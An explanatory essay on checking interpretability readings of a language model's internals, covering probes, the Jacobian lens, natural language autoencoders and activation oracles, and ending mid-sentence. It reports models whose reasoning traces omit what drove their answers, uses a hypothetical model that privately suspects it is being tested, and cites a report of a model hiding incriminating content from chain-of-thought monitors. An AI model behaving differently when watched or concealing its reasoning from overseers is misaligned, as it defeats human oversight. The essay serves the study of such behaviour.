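# Internal readouts as anchors for a language model's reasoning, and how interpretability claims are checked

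## What is read inside a model and what could anchor it

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network computes a probability for every token that could come next, a sampling rule picks one, and the computation runs again on the lengthened text. The network computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, several dozen in a typical model. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every position in the text, mixes in information from earlier positions, and passes the changed list to the next layer. An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one position. A text of 500 tokens in a model with 40 layers produces 20,000 activations, each typically thousands of numbers long. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), a study of one way of reading activations, writes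 the activations of a model $M$ at layer $\ell$ for an input $x$ as a matrix $H_\ell^M(x)$, with one row for each token and one column for each number in the list. Its experiments use only layer 18.

Many models also write at length before they answer, and this text is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. If someone asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model will typically write that it needs the third side, use the Pythagorean theorem to get 13 cm, and add the three sides to get 30 cm. Anyone can follow that text, but the activations behind it are unlabelled numbers, so researchers need an instrument to interpret them. An instrument is any method that turns activations into statements or scores about the model's internal state, and each such statement or score is a reading. Probes, the Jacobian lens, natural language autoencoders and activation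 oracles are all instruments. Some return a number, some a list of words, and some a sentence in plain English. A fluent reading is not necessarily accurate. An activation oracle, for example, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that its answers come with no sign of certainty, and the developers of one such oracle concede that it often answers when its confidence is low.

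In a hypothetical case, a model is reconciling invoices for what may or may not be a real office. Step 12 of its trace is about comparing two totals, but someone applies an instrument to the activations at that step and gets the reading "at step 12 the model suspected a test". Developers care whether a model suspects a test because a model that behaves well only when it detects an evaluation will pass the evaluation. When a model represents that it is being tested, whether or not it says so, this is usually called evaluation awareness.

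### Trace or internals

Whether the reading can anchor the trace and what anchors the reading are separate questions that are easy to confuse. The reading mentions a test and the trace does not, which suggests that the trace left something out. But if the instrument returns a sentence about tests for one activation in five, whatever the model is doing, then the instrument is at fault and the trace may have left nothing out. The mismatch looks the same in both cases, so until someone has checked the reading against something else, we can't use it to correct the trace.

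Researchers disagree about whether a model's reasoning traces should be checked against its internals or the other way around. In the Oxford-led paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues want to ground traces in model internals. They base this on experiments in which the trace omitted what drove the answer. When researchers reordered multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% where the bias pointed to wrong answers, and the written explanations never mentioned the ordering. When a prompt contained a planted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In the example closest to an internal reading, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that it partly uses something like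 a lookup table ("something near 36 plus something near 60"), but when they asked the model how it got the sum, it described digit-by-digit addition with carrying.

Those models are several generations old, but doubts about the chain of thought apply to current models too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. The evidence that GPT-6 Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to do so. OpenAI concluded that auditing needs techniques beyond the chain of thought.

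One remedy Barez and colleagues propose is causal validation, in which researchers find the activations that go with each written step, swap or delete them, and see whether the answer changes. They acknowledge that such edits can unintentionally shift meaning, that the tools need a great deal of computing and may not scale to larger models, and that even experts find the results hard to interpret.

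*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the written trace is the thing to check, partly for practical reasons. The companies behind many frontier systems do not share weights or activations, and internal representations are hard to interpret even for those who have them. With a trace, a checker can redo the arithmetic, run a program-like trace as a program, or replay a log of tool calls. The paper also gives a theoretical reason. One pass through the layers has a fixed depth, so a model cannot, within that pass, carry out a search whose number of steps grows with the difficulty of the problem. Writing down intermediate steps gets round this limit, because each step becomes input to the next pass. In an idealised setting, a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) that may write $t(n)$ tokens on an input of length $n$ can simulate any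 Turing-machine computation of $t(n)$ steps. On this view, the trace is more than a commentary on hidden work, because much of the work of a long problem is done in it.

Nwadike and colleagues reply to the charge of unfaithfulness that faithfulness is something to measure and improve, and that imperfect faithfulness does not disqualify traces. They cite *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), in which Zaman and Srivastava object to the experiments with planted hints. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since any linear narrative compresses a computation spread over many components. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the traces that the hint test marked as unfaithful were faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned the hint more often when given a larger reasoning budget, up to 90% of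 the time in some settings. And a hint that the trace never mentions can still affect the answer through the trace, by changing which steps the model writes. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that all traces are faithful, only that omitting a hint does not prove a trace unfaithful.

The disagreement is narrower than the papers' titles suggest. Nwadike and colleagues separate the validity of a trace (are the steps correct?) from its faithfulness (do they reflect what the model relied on?), and a checker can settle validity from the written trace alone. In the invoice case, every written step may be valid and the totals may match, but checking them would not reveal a suspicion the model never wrote down. The Oxford group is right to look for such a suspicion in the model's internals, and its critics are right that reading the internals is not itself a check. What the internals can offer depends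 on whether anything anchors the reading.

### What counts as an anchor

An anchor is a reference point for checking a reading. It must be obtained independently of the reading, be able to contradict it, and concern the same claim.

Repeating a measurement does not provide independent evidence. If a researcher asks the same activation oracle about step 12 ten times and gets the same answer each time, this shows only that the oracle is consistent. Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* that taking many measurements from one pipeline does not make them independent evidence. Using two different instruments may not help either, if both were trained on the same incorrect labels.

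A test can contradict a reading only if it has more than one possible result. Suppose someone checks the reading by asking whether the trace is "consistent with" a hidden suspicion. A trace that doesn't mention a suspicion is equally consistent with the model having a hidden one and having none. Raynal and colleagues call a test weak when all the remaining hypotheses predict essentially the same outcome, and say researchers should record such a test as uninformative and not count it as support afterwards. Their framework is a proposal that hasn't been empirically validated, though this part of it doesn't need to be.

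The anchor must bear on the same claim as the reading, which is the condition people most easily overlook. Whoever built the invoice task knows, independently of the instrument, whether it was a test. That knowledge can contradict a reading that the task was a test, so it can anchor a claim about the task. It cannot anchor the claim that the model *suspected* a test, because a model may fail to notice a real test or suspect one where none exists.

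An anchor must be able to show that a reading is wrong, but it need not give the correct answer every time. This is a weaker requirement than for an external oracle, which is an independent source that gives the correct answer for each case. (An activation oracle, despite its name, is an instrument and not an external oracle.) An answer key for arithmetic problems is an external oracle for readings about intermediate sums. Some researchers argue that no external oracle currently exists for beliefs and intentions.

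### Four claims in one sentence

"At step 12 the model suspected a test" can mean at least four things, and different evidence would refute each. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) provides most of the concepts needed to distinguish them. (Mechanistic interpretability is the search for the causal workings inside a network.) Ayonrinde and Jaburi paraphrase three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding that a pattern of activations must meet before it counts as representing a property: information, use and misrepresentation.

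The weakest version is a claim of presence, namely that the activations at step 12 contain information about whether the task is a test. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's notation, the activations $h(x)$ share enough mutual information $I(h(x); Z)$ with the property $Z$ that someone could train a classifier to predict $Z$ from $h(x)$ successfully. Establishing this requires a collection of tests and ordinary tasks rather than a single step, and the claim fails if readings at comparable steps are the same for both. An instrument's failure to detect a property is weaker evidence of absence than it may seem, because the instrument can miss information that is there. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* therefore distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether the oracle can put it into words.

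An activation contains a lot of information that the model never uses, so showing that information is present does not show that the model uses it. The claim of use adds that the information affects what the model does, so performance on the relevant task should suffer when an experimenter removes it. In the invoice case, the experimenter has to name the behaviour to measure, such as whether the model reports a discrepancy it could have hidden. If the model reports discrepancies exactly as often after a single deletion of the information about tests, that is evidence against use, but it does not rule it out. Barez and colleagues describe networks with several routes to the same result, in which one route takes over when another is blocked.

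A readout may detect something the model uses but have the wrong label. Test tasks, for example, tend to have tidy wording, round numbers and invented company names. In any collection where tidy wording and suspicion of tests occur together, a pattern that responds to the wording will look like the suspicion. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability, describe a parallel case in which the honest examples in the data are also the formal ones, so nothing in the data favours one label over the other. Researchers can check the label by using tests written in untidy prose and real tasks written in tidy prose. If the readings follow the prose, the label was wrong. The misrepresentation criterion supplies a stronger check, in which an experimenter copies the pattern from a test into the activations for an ordinary task. If the label is right, the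 model should become more likely to mistake the ordinary task for a test. If the model's sentences only become more formal, the pattern means something else.

All of this could hold without the model having suspected anything in the ordinary sense. A model writing a story about an exam presumably represents tests and uses that representation without taking itself to be sitting one. The strongest claim is that the reading shows a belief, an intention or a disposition (a tendency to act or speak in a certain way if certain conditions arise). Roughly, it would count against a disposition if the conditions were brought about and the model did not act accordingly. If the reading is supposed to show a belief that this task is a test, it would count against that if the reading stayed the same after the model received good evidence that the task was real, or appeared just as strongly when a character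 in the text was being tested. Passing these checks makes the attribution more reasonable, but whether it is true depends partly on what we count as a belief, which experiments on activations cannot settle.

### The causal ladder

The evidence for these claims differs in kind as well as in amount. Joshi and colleagues sort it using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs: association (A and B go together), intervention (changing A changes B), and counterfactual (in this particular case, changing A would have changed B). Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the rung above. Their running example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request; a jailbreak is a prompt that gets it to comply. In the table, $h$ is the internal state at some layer, $y$ is refusal or compliance, and $do(h := \tilde{h})$ means that the experimenter sets the state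 to a chosen value instead of waiting for it to occur.

| Rung | Question | Quantity | What an answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Does the state go with refusal? | $p(y \mid h)$ against $p(y)$ | One can decode refusal from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing the state change refusal? | $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ against $p(y)$ | A change here alters refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
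| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where a jailbreak worked, what change would have produced refusal? | $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde{h}}(x_0)$ for the observed prompt $x_0$ | In this run, the change would have caused refusal | What happens on other prompts |

Showing that information is present in a model requires evidence of association, while showing that the model uses it requires intervention. A claim about the cause of behavior in a single run, such as "the model reported the discrepancy because it suspected a test at step 12", is counterfactual. Investigators most want to make this kind of claim after an incident, but Joshi and colleagues argue that the usual experiments do not establish it. A proper counterfactual takes three steps: inferring from the observed run everything else that contributed to the result, changing the one variable, and recomputing with the rest held fixed. Activation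 patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, performs only the second step.

An experimenter can rerun a network on the identical input with one activation changed, but must still decide what else to hold fixed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that networks are deterministic functions and that experiments on them are perfectly repeatable. That is a good reason to think such a rerun shows what would have happened otherwise, and Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when patching and counterfactuals coincide. But if the model suspected a test at step 12, it may well have begun to at step 3. Deleting the suspicion at step 12 would then leave it in the activations at earlier positions, which step 12 draws on. "The same run without the suspicion" could therefore mean several different runs, depending on where the suspicion is removed.

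Evidence from the right rung is still not enough if it fits more than one hypothesis. Joshi and colleagues illustrate how conclusions depend on the available tests with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Evidence identifies a quantity only when it rules out the other values the quantity could have. Another 2026 paper titled *Position*, on the assumptions behind causal claims, recommends that researchers who use causal language state in the abstract that the claim is causal, name the strategy and the assumptions that support it, stress-test at least one core assumption, and explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail. Its cautionary example is a well-known 2023 study that used patching to find a circuit (a set of components that together carry out a task) in GPT-2 without stating the assumptions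 behind that claim. A year later, other researchers showed that a naive form of patching can produce illusions, in which the direction an experimenter edits is not the one the behaviour depends on.

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often the wording of interpretability claims goes beyond what the method can establish. They collected 186 claims from 50 papers dated 2021 to 2026, drawn from major machine-learning and language-processing conferences, their workshops and preprints. They placed each claim on a ladder with three rungs (association, intervention and counterfactual), once for what the method can establish and once for what the wording asserts. The gap is the number of rungs by which the wording exceeds the method. "Correlates with" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "represents" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. Claude Opus 4.5 did the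 primary annotation, and seven language models then classified all the claims again under the same codebook. The researchers had a smaller part in the annotation. They defined the rungs, reviewed the worked examples that guided the models, adjudicated about 25 claims, and arranged a check of 43 claims against the original papers, in which 84% needed no correction.

Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% could be read as claiming more than the method supports (95% confidence interval roughly 44% to 63%). Most of these overshot by one rung, typically by describing a patching result as "the circuit". Of all claims, 12.4% overshot by two rungs, typically by reporting a probe result as what the model "encodes". Abstracts were no worse than the body of the papers. The mean gap rate was 0.64 for papers on circuit discovery and 0.35 for applied papers.

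The headline figure is less firm than it looks. It dropped to 47% when the researchers excused claims whose gap rested only on a definite article or a conventional verb. The seven models agreed moderately on which rung the wording belonged to (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and models that learned from the same literature may share its conventions. The study also ignored hedges, counting "may encode" as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues therefore insist that it measures what a reader could take away and is not evidence that the findings are unreliable. That is still the useful quantity for someone who has to judge a reading. A probe score at step 12, written up as "the model represents that it is under test", would fall in the two-rung group.

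### Claims that can fail

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability requires explanations to be falsifiable, to concern the model itself, to refer to real entities in it, and to trace causes step by step. Falsifiability is an old requirement, and interpretability research has often failed to meet it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a critique by Leavitt and Morcos, who argued that heatmaps and component visualisations often help researchers build intuitions without making claims that an experiment could disprove. Causal methods do better. But according to the same paper, a falsifiable claim for debugging a model requires a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervention, and clear criteria for success or failure, and many current interpretations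 lack these.

Even careful researchers run into trouble when the criteria are not fixed. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network, each credible on its own. A third study found that both were partly correct, and that they could not be compared directly because their experimental methods differed.

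Researchers can apply a minimum test to nearly any reading. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating an explanation as a hypothesis and testing it against the possibility that random computation would have produced one just as good. The researcher repeatedly scrambles the network's weights or shuffles the labels, applies the same method each time, and counts how often the randomized versions score as well as the real one. An explanation that does not beat them has clearly failed.

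For the invoice case, a refutable version of the reading could consist of two predictions, given here with invented numbers. On 200 fresh tasks, half of them tests and half real, with prose style balanced between the halves, the instrument separates tests from real tasks at least 80% of the time. Deleting the pattern it relies on lowers the rate at which the model reports discrepancies by at least ten percentage points, while deleting a random pattern of the same size does not. Together these are a much weaker claim than "the model suspected a test", and the researcher has to write them down before running the tasks.

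## How the main instruments produce a reading

A researcher trying to separate tests from real tasks in the invoice case would most likely start with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a label from activations. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to check whether a layer's activations contained information such as syntactic categories or sentence length. The Jacobian lens, natural language autoencoders and activation oracles are newer and return words instead of a score.

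### Probes and trait directions

The simplest probe is a subtraction. The researcher runs the model on labelled examples, records the activation at one layer and position in each, and takes the difference between the two group averages:

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-}$$

Here $\mu_{+}$ is the mean activation over examples that have the label, and $\mu_{-}$ is the mean over examples that lack it. Their difference $v$ is a direction in the space of activations. The score of a new activation $h$ is the inner product $v \cdot h$, computed by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A threshold halfway between the groups turns the score into a yes or no.

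As an invented example, suppose activations have only two entries, averaging (4, 1) on tests and (1, 2) on ordinary tasks. Then $v$ is (3, −1), and the midpoint between the two averages scores 6. A new activation of (3, 2) scores 7, which is more than 6, so the probe classifies it as a test.

Many probes replace the subtraction with training. They compute $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and an optimiser adjusts $w$ and $b$ to bring the outputs as close as possible to the labels. A trait direction usually comes from the same subtraction, between examples in which the model shows a trait, such as flattery, and examples in which it doesn't. Researchers can also build a direction for a concept that has no natural opposite. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) asked a model to "Tell me about" a concept, recorded the activation just before its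 answer, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*).

These constructions guarantee only a match with the labels, on examples like those used to build them. The labels rarely come from the model's internal state. In the invoice case, they record whether somebody built the task as a test. If the model's suspicions happen to be accurate, the fitting can't separate the model's suspicion that the task is a test from the fact that it is one. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the machine-learning platform Hugging Face, notes that a direction built from contrasting examples may also mix the intended concept with whatever else differs between them. For example, if the honest examples are also the formal ones, the direction would mix honesty with formality.

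### The Jacobian lens

With a probe, someone has to choose the property in advance. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, needs no labels and has a direction ready for every token in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built it around a causal question: if this activation were slightly different, what would the model become more likely to say? For each layer $\ell$ they compute

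$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the activation at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number of the final activation changes as the $j$-th number of the earlier one changes. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over starting positions, later positions and prompts. For activations with $d$ numbers, the result is one $d \times d$ matrix per layer.

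Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to pretraining data. For each sequence, they ran the model forward, then backpropagation (the procedure that computes slopes during training) once for each of the $d$ numbers in the final activation. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, they stopped at the second-to-last layer by default because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

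To read an activation, they apply the matrix and then the model's own output step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Multiplying $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ takes the place of running the activation through the remaining layers. The function norm rescales the result, as the model does before producing output. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, which the model uses to turn a final activation into one score per token, then produces the scores, and softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1. The researcher reads the tokens with the highest values. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the inner product of the activation with one row of $W_U J_\ell$. The J-lens is thus a large set of probes, one per token, whose directions come from the model's slopes rather than from labels.

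The averaging is meant to separate what an activation generally disposes the model to say from its effect in one particular prompt. Suppose an activation represents the idea of a spider. A nudge in that direction makes "eight" more likely in a prompt that asks how many legs the animal has, may favour "dust" in a prompt about an old attic, and favours "spider" in a prompt that asks for the animal's name. The slopes from any single prompt mix these effects. Over many prompts, the particular uses should differ and mostly average out, while the tendency to say "spider" when there is occasion to should recur. This argument is theoretical, and it requires the corpus to use each concept in varied ways. If the corpus nearly always uses a concept in one way, that use will survive the averaging.

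*J-Space* gives a small example using Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, and the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens lists "spiders" from layer 21 and ranks it first at layers 22 to 24, then lists "legs" and "claws". The article compares it with the logit lens, an older method that omits the matrix and applies the output step directly to the activation, as if every layer used the same coordinates. The logit lens lists filler such as "been" and "not" at lower layers, and "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26.

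Another older method, the tuned lens, also fits a matrix for each layer, but trains it to predict the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip the intermediate step. On a question with the answer "red" and the unspoken intermediate step "Mars", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network, while the J-lens went through "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who reviewed the work at Anthropic's request, explains the difference in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. A regression learns to predict what the model will probably represent by the last layer from what it represents at the current one, so it picks up associations that later layers have yet to compute. The J-lens's infinitesimal nudge is too small to trigger that computation, so its effect stays closer to what the activation already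 contains.

By construction, $J_\ell$ correctly describes the mean effect of small changes over the corpus. A reading goes beyond that guarantee because it applies the matrix to a whole activation from one prompt. Only an intervention can establish whether "spider" matters to the answer on that prompt. The vocabulary also limits what a reading can show. Gurnee and colleagues report that "blackmail", which is more than one token, appears only as "black", and that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related. Readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, become plain next-token predictions in the last few, and sometimes make no sense in between. If "test" appeared on the list at step 12 of the invoice task, the list would not show whether the model represented its situation as a test or merely represented the word.

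A J-lens and a probe can both work properly and still disagree. Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a snippet of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens, but a mean-difference probe for Python code barely moved after they had removed the part of it that the J-lens directions could express. Across four such properties, with 24 examples each, the instruction left the probe within about one standard deviation of its baseline, while real examples moved it by three to six. The opposite also happened when a sentence in the past tense raised the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. So a disagreement between the two instruments doesn't by itself show that either is wrong, since one may be tracking a property of the text and the other a word the model is ready to use.

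### What the lens mostly picks up

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, looked at the mathematics of the J-lens in August 2026. They treat the rest of the network as a function $f$ from an activation $h$ to the average of the final activations that follow it, and ask how the averaged slopes relate to the best straight-line approximation of $f$. Least squares gives the slope of that approximation:

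$$W^* = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

A result known as Stein's lemma says that if the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average of the local slopes is exactly $W^*$. In that case the J-lens is the best linear guess at what the model will represent at its output, now and later. Two errors remain in practice. A straight line cannot follow a curved function, and real activations are not Gaussian, so the average slope departs from $W^*$. On Qwen3-8B, the only model they tested, Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrink as the layer approaches the output, which would explain why early readouts are noise. (Their formula for the total adds the squared norm of a difference in slopes to a squared prediction error. That is strictly correct only for activations scaled to unit covariance.)

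This result is in tension with the argument for using Jacobians instead of regression. If activations were Gaussian, the averaged Jacobian would be a regression slope, so it should pick up the associations that Nanda wants to keep out. The J-lens's advantage over the tuned lens must then come from activations not being Gaussian, or from the two methods having different targets, since the tuned lens predicts only the next token. Neither paper distinguishes between these explanations.

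In the second half of the analysis, Yan and colleagues examine which pairs of positions contribute most to the average. They define the energy of a pair as the squared size of its Jacobian, which measures how strongly a small change at position $t$ carries through to the final activation at position $t'$. They find that a small share of pairs holds most of the energy, and that these pairs fall into two patterns. In the first, which they call short horizons, $t'$ is equal or close to $t$, so the activation mainly affects the model's immediate output. In the second, which they call sparse concepts, a few positions influence many later ones or receive influence from many earlier ones. On this account, the lens's "now or later" mostly reflects effects on the next word or so, plus the contribution of a few key positions.

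They then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs, using 200 examples, and scored each version on six kinds of task. One score counts how many of the final layers already rank the true next token first. The other counts the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate concept appears among the top ten words.

| Pairs of positions used | Final layers that rank the next token first | Places where the concept appears |
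|---|---|---|
| All (the original J-lens) | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Top 20% by energy | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Top 1% by energy | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| All except same position | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Dropping the weak pairs helped, which fits the idea that they add noise. The attempt to separate the two patterns failed. A lens built only from same-position slopes kept 91% of the concepts, though it should have lost most of them if concepts came mainly from the few influential positions. Yan and colleagues say that the two patterns are more deeply coupled than their plots suggested, and call the work unfinished. The concept score is also weak because it doesn't penalize false alarms. A lens that listed the right concept everywhere, including where the model had no use for it, would score highest.

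Because the horizon is short, a J-lens reading may be only an early view of the text, for example when "test" appears in the lens at step 12 and "test payment" appears in the trace two words later.

### Attempts to replicate the lens

One independent attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens failed. It used GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million), with a J-lens computed from only 30 text sequences. The main test compared how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 new prompts. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. At the remaining layer it did better by about one rank, roughly 220 against 221. It also did worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, and this gap grew with distance in the larger model.

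The small sample probably doesn't explain the J-lens's poor results on GPT-2. Refitting on 150 sequences changed almost nothing, and Gurnee and colleagues had found on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the logit lens at recovering intermediate concepts. The choice of test matters more. Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token, so the main GPT-2 result agrees with theirs. They consider this a strength, because a lens that anticipates the output tends to miss the steps before it. The poor results on later tokens are harder to explain, since the J-lens matrix averages effects on later output. But nobody checked whether the lens found intermediate concepts in GPT-2, which its developers say is its purpose, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on that model.

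In the same experiment, when the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the numbers in the matrix, the J-lens scored best at 7 of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, its top-ranked token was always one of nine filler tokens, such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often correct, so a lens can score well without reading anything from the model's internal state.

Nanda wrote his review from an advance draft, not in reply to the GPT-2 result, but it includes a partial replication on a much larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He and two junior colleagues fitted the lens on 25 prompts, skipping the first four tokens of each because their activations were unusually large. Skipping early tokens also helped on GPT-2, where it improved the typical rank in early layers about twentyfold, but the lens still did not come out ahead. On tasks with a known intermediate concept, the lens worked for multilingual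 prompts and misspelled words. Nanda also counts word association as a success despite poor scores, because his dataset accepted only one correct answer. The lens failed on poetry and arithmetic, which he attributes to possible experimenter error or a weaker model. On two-step factual questions, the intermediate answer could not be distinguished from the final one.

He is persuaded that the lens finds something real, but expects it to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. He would use it to generate hypotheses, and wants more data on how often it is wrong. The support so far is strongest on Anthropic's models, partial on one Qwen model, and absent on GPT-2, so anyone applying the lens to a new model should first confirm it works there.

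### Natural language autoencoders

A list of single words cannot say "the model thinks the office is invented". A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, can. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The first, here called the describer, receives an activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the rebuilder, receives only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Training lowers the squared error between the two:

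$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\, \| h - R(z) \|^2 \,\right]$$

Here $h$ is an activation scaled to length 1, $z$ is a text that the describer $D$ samples for $h$, and $R(z)$ is the activation that the rebuilder $R$ produces from $z$. The rebuilder is trained by ordinary regression, and the describer by reinforcement learning. The describer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write those from which the rebuilder rebuilt the activation most accurately.

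Starting from plain copies of the model produced nonsense, because the model had never met an activation where a word should be. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text up to the cut, and taught the describer to produce the summary from the activation at the cut and the rebuilder to do the reverse. They report success as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

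$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h \| h - \bar{h} \|^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The warm start reached 0.3 to 0.4 and full training 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the remaining squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give.

### Whether reconstruction is an anchor

Reconstruction seems to give the instrument a built-in anchor. The activation exists before anyone describes it, and a bad reconstruction is evidence against the description. If the FVE on fresh activations is well above zero, the text must carry information about the activation, because otherwise the rebuilder could not do better than predicting the average activation.

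An anchor must also concern the same claim as the reading, but the loss measures only how well the rebuilder recovers the activation from the describer's text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to what the activation contains. For example, if the words "test" and "holiday" were swapped in everything a trained describer writes, and swapped back before the rebuilder reads the text, the reconstructions and the loss would not change. But a person reading the swapped text would conclude that the model suspected a holiday rather than a test.

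In practice the words keep roughly their ordinary meanings because of the warm start and a penalty for drifting away from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly each time, and the gap did not widen with training. This is good evidence that the information lies in the meaning of the text rather than its exact wording, though the descriptions could still be false. The summaries in the warm start described the preceding text, so the describer first learned to describe the content of a document. When it later writes that the model suspects something, it is applying that skill to a kind of statement for which it never had a correct example.

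A false statement in an NLA description can improve the reconstruction. These descriptions often include details that are not in the text, such as the name of a particular king when the passage only concerns his dynasty. Such a detail still helps the rebuilder get close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and found that removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones. Among the false claims, removing those related to the topic did more damage than removing unrelated ones. Both effects were noisy in individual cases, and the researchers conclude that the rebuilder is only a weak check on any one claim.

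Squared error also gives the most weight to whatever makes up most of the activation, which may not be what an investigator cares about. Gurnee and colleagues estimated that a small set of J-lens directions never accounts for more than 10% of an activation's variance, although that part strongly influences what the model reports. An NLA with an FVE of 0.8 leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, so in principle it could miss that part entirely. A higher FVE also does not reliably mean a more informative description. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they revealed facts known in advance. Differences between the models make this comparison hard to interpret.

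Gurnee and colleagues tried a design that keeps the rebuilder from adapting to the describer. They first train the rebuilder to turn a phrase into the direction typical of contexts where the model is about to produce that phrase, and then freeze it. A second model proposes about ten short phrases, and the method reconstructs the activation only by adding up the corresponding directions. The researchers suspect that this leaves less room for invented content. However, the reconstruction explains only 31% of the variance, so fixing the meanings of the phrases seems to make it considerably less accurate. The 31% is measured after rescaling the activations and is not directly comparable with an FVE.

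Reconstruction can still provide a limited check on the invoice reading. Suppose the description at step 12 includes the sentence "the model suspects a test". A researcher could delete or negate that sentence and see whether the rebuilt activation gets worse. If neither change makes a difference, the reconstruction is no evidence for the sentence, even if the overall FVE is high.

### Activation oracles

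An activation oracle answers a question about a model's activations, whereas an NLA writes about them without being given a question. Anthropic describes how to make an oracle from a copy of the model under study. The prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation, identifies the layer they came from, and asks a question in plain English. In the oracle's first layer, the method adds each activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder. The oracle then answers in words, which it learns to do through supervised training on questions paired with correct answers.

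Correct answers have to come from somewhere, and Anthropic used three sources:

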